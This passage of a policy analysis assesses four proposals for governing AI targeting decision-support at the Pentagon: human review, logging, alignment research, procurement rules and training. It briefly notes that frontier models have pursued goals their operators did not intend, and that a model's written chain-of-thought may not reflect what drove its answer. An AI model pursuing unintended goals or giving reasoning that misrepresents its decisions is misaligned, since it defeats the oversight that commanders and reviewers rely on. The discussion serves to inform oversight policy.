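Rosen and Anderson-Samways address decision support directly, with four proposals for the Pentagon.

Their first and most important recommendation would extend Directive 3000.09 to cover AI decision-support systems. A specific person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement, people would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the Pentagon would keep logs and conduct legal reviews. The number of reviewers needed depends on the pace of the war. If there were four stages and each review took 15 minutes, every target would need an hour. At 500 targets a day, the top of the range reported for Iran, that would require 63 people on eight-hour shifts, far fewer than the 2,000 in the targeting cell of 2003. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, it would take 3,000 people. The Pentagon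 probably could not carry out all the reviews and still meet that goal. Four reviews would also catch little more than one if every reviewer saw the same entry and the same image.

Logs are a sound idea, but the memo puts too much weight on chain-of-thought traces, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Image classifiers and hand-written rules don't produce these traces, and a language model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer. A record of the model version, the inputs, the score and the age of the data would help an investigator more.

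The second proposal is to fund research on testing, protecting systems against tampering and keeping them in line with their operators' intent. Realistic exercises under time pressure would be a good use of the money, since there is little evidence on how serving crews perform with these tools. The memo discusses misalignment at length, meaning cases where a model pursues goals its operators did not intend. Researchers have seen this in experiments with frontier models, and it could become a serious danger as the software does more by itself. But the documented military failures so far involve broad rules, unreliable links and old data, which are cheaper to fix.

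Third, the Pentagon would buy only software that resists manipulation, reliably follows its operators' intent and can be monitored, and might require suppliers to declare what they can't explain about it. The government has the most influence over a supplier when it is deciding what to buy. The requirement would be stronger if suppliers also had to state the conditions in which the software was tested. That statement would also give both sides of a dispute like Anthropic's something to measure.

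The fourth proposal is better training for operators, commanders and technical staff. This is hard to oppose, but its value depends on whether trainees practise catching real errors or only hear about them.

The memo lists outdated data among the dangers, but none of its four proposals would make anyone responsible for keeping a target database current. The Pentagon could add a rule requiring each entry to show when it was last checked, and by whom, before it reaches a recommender.
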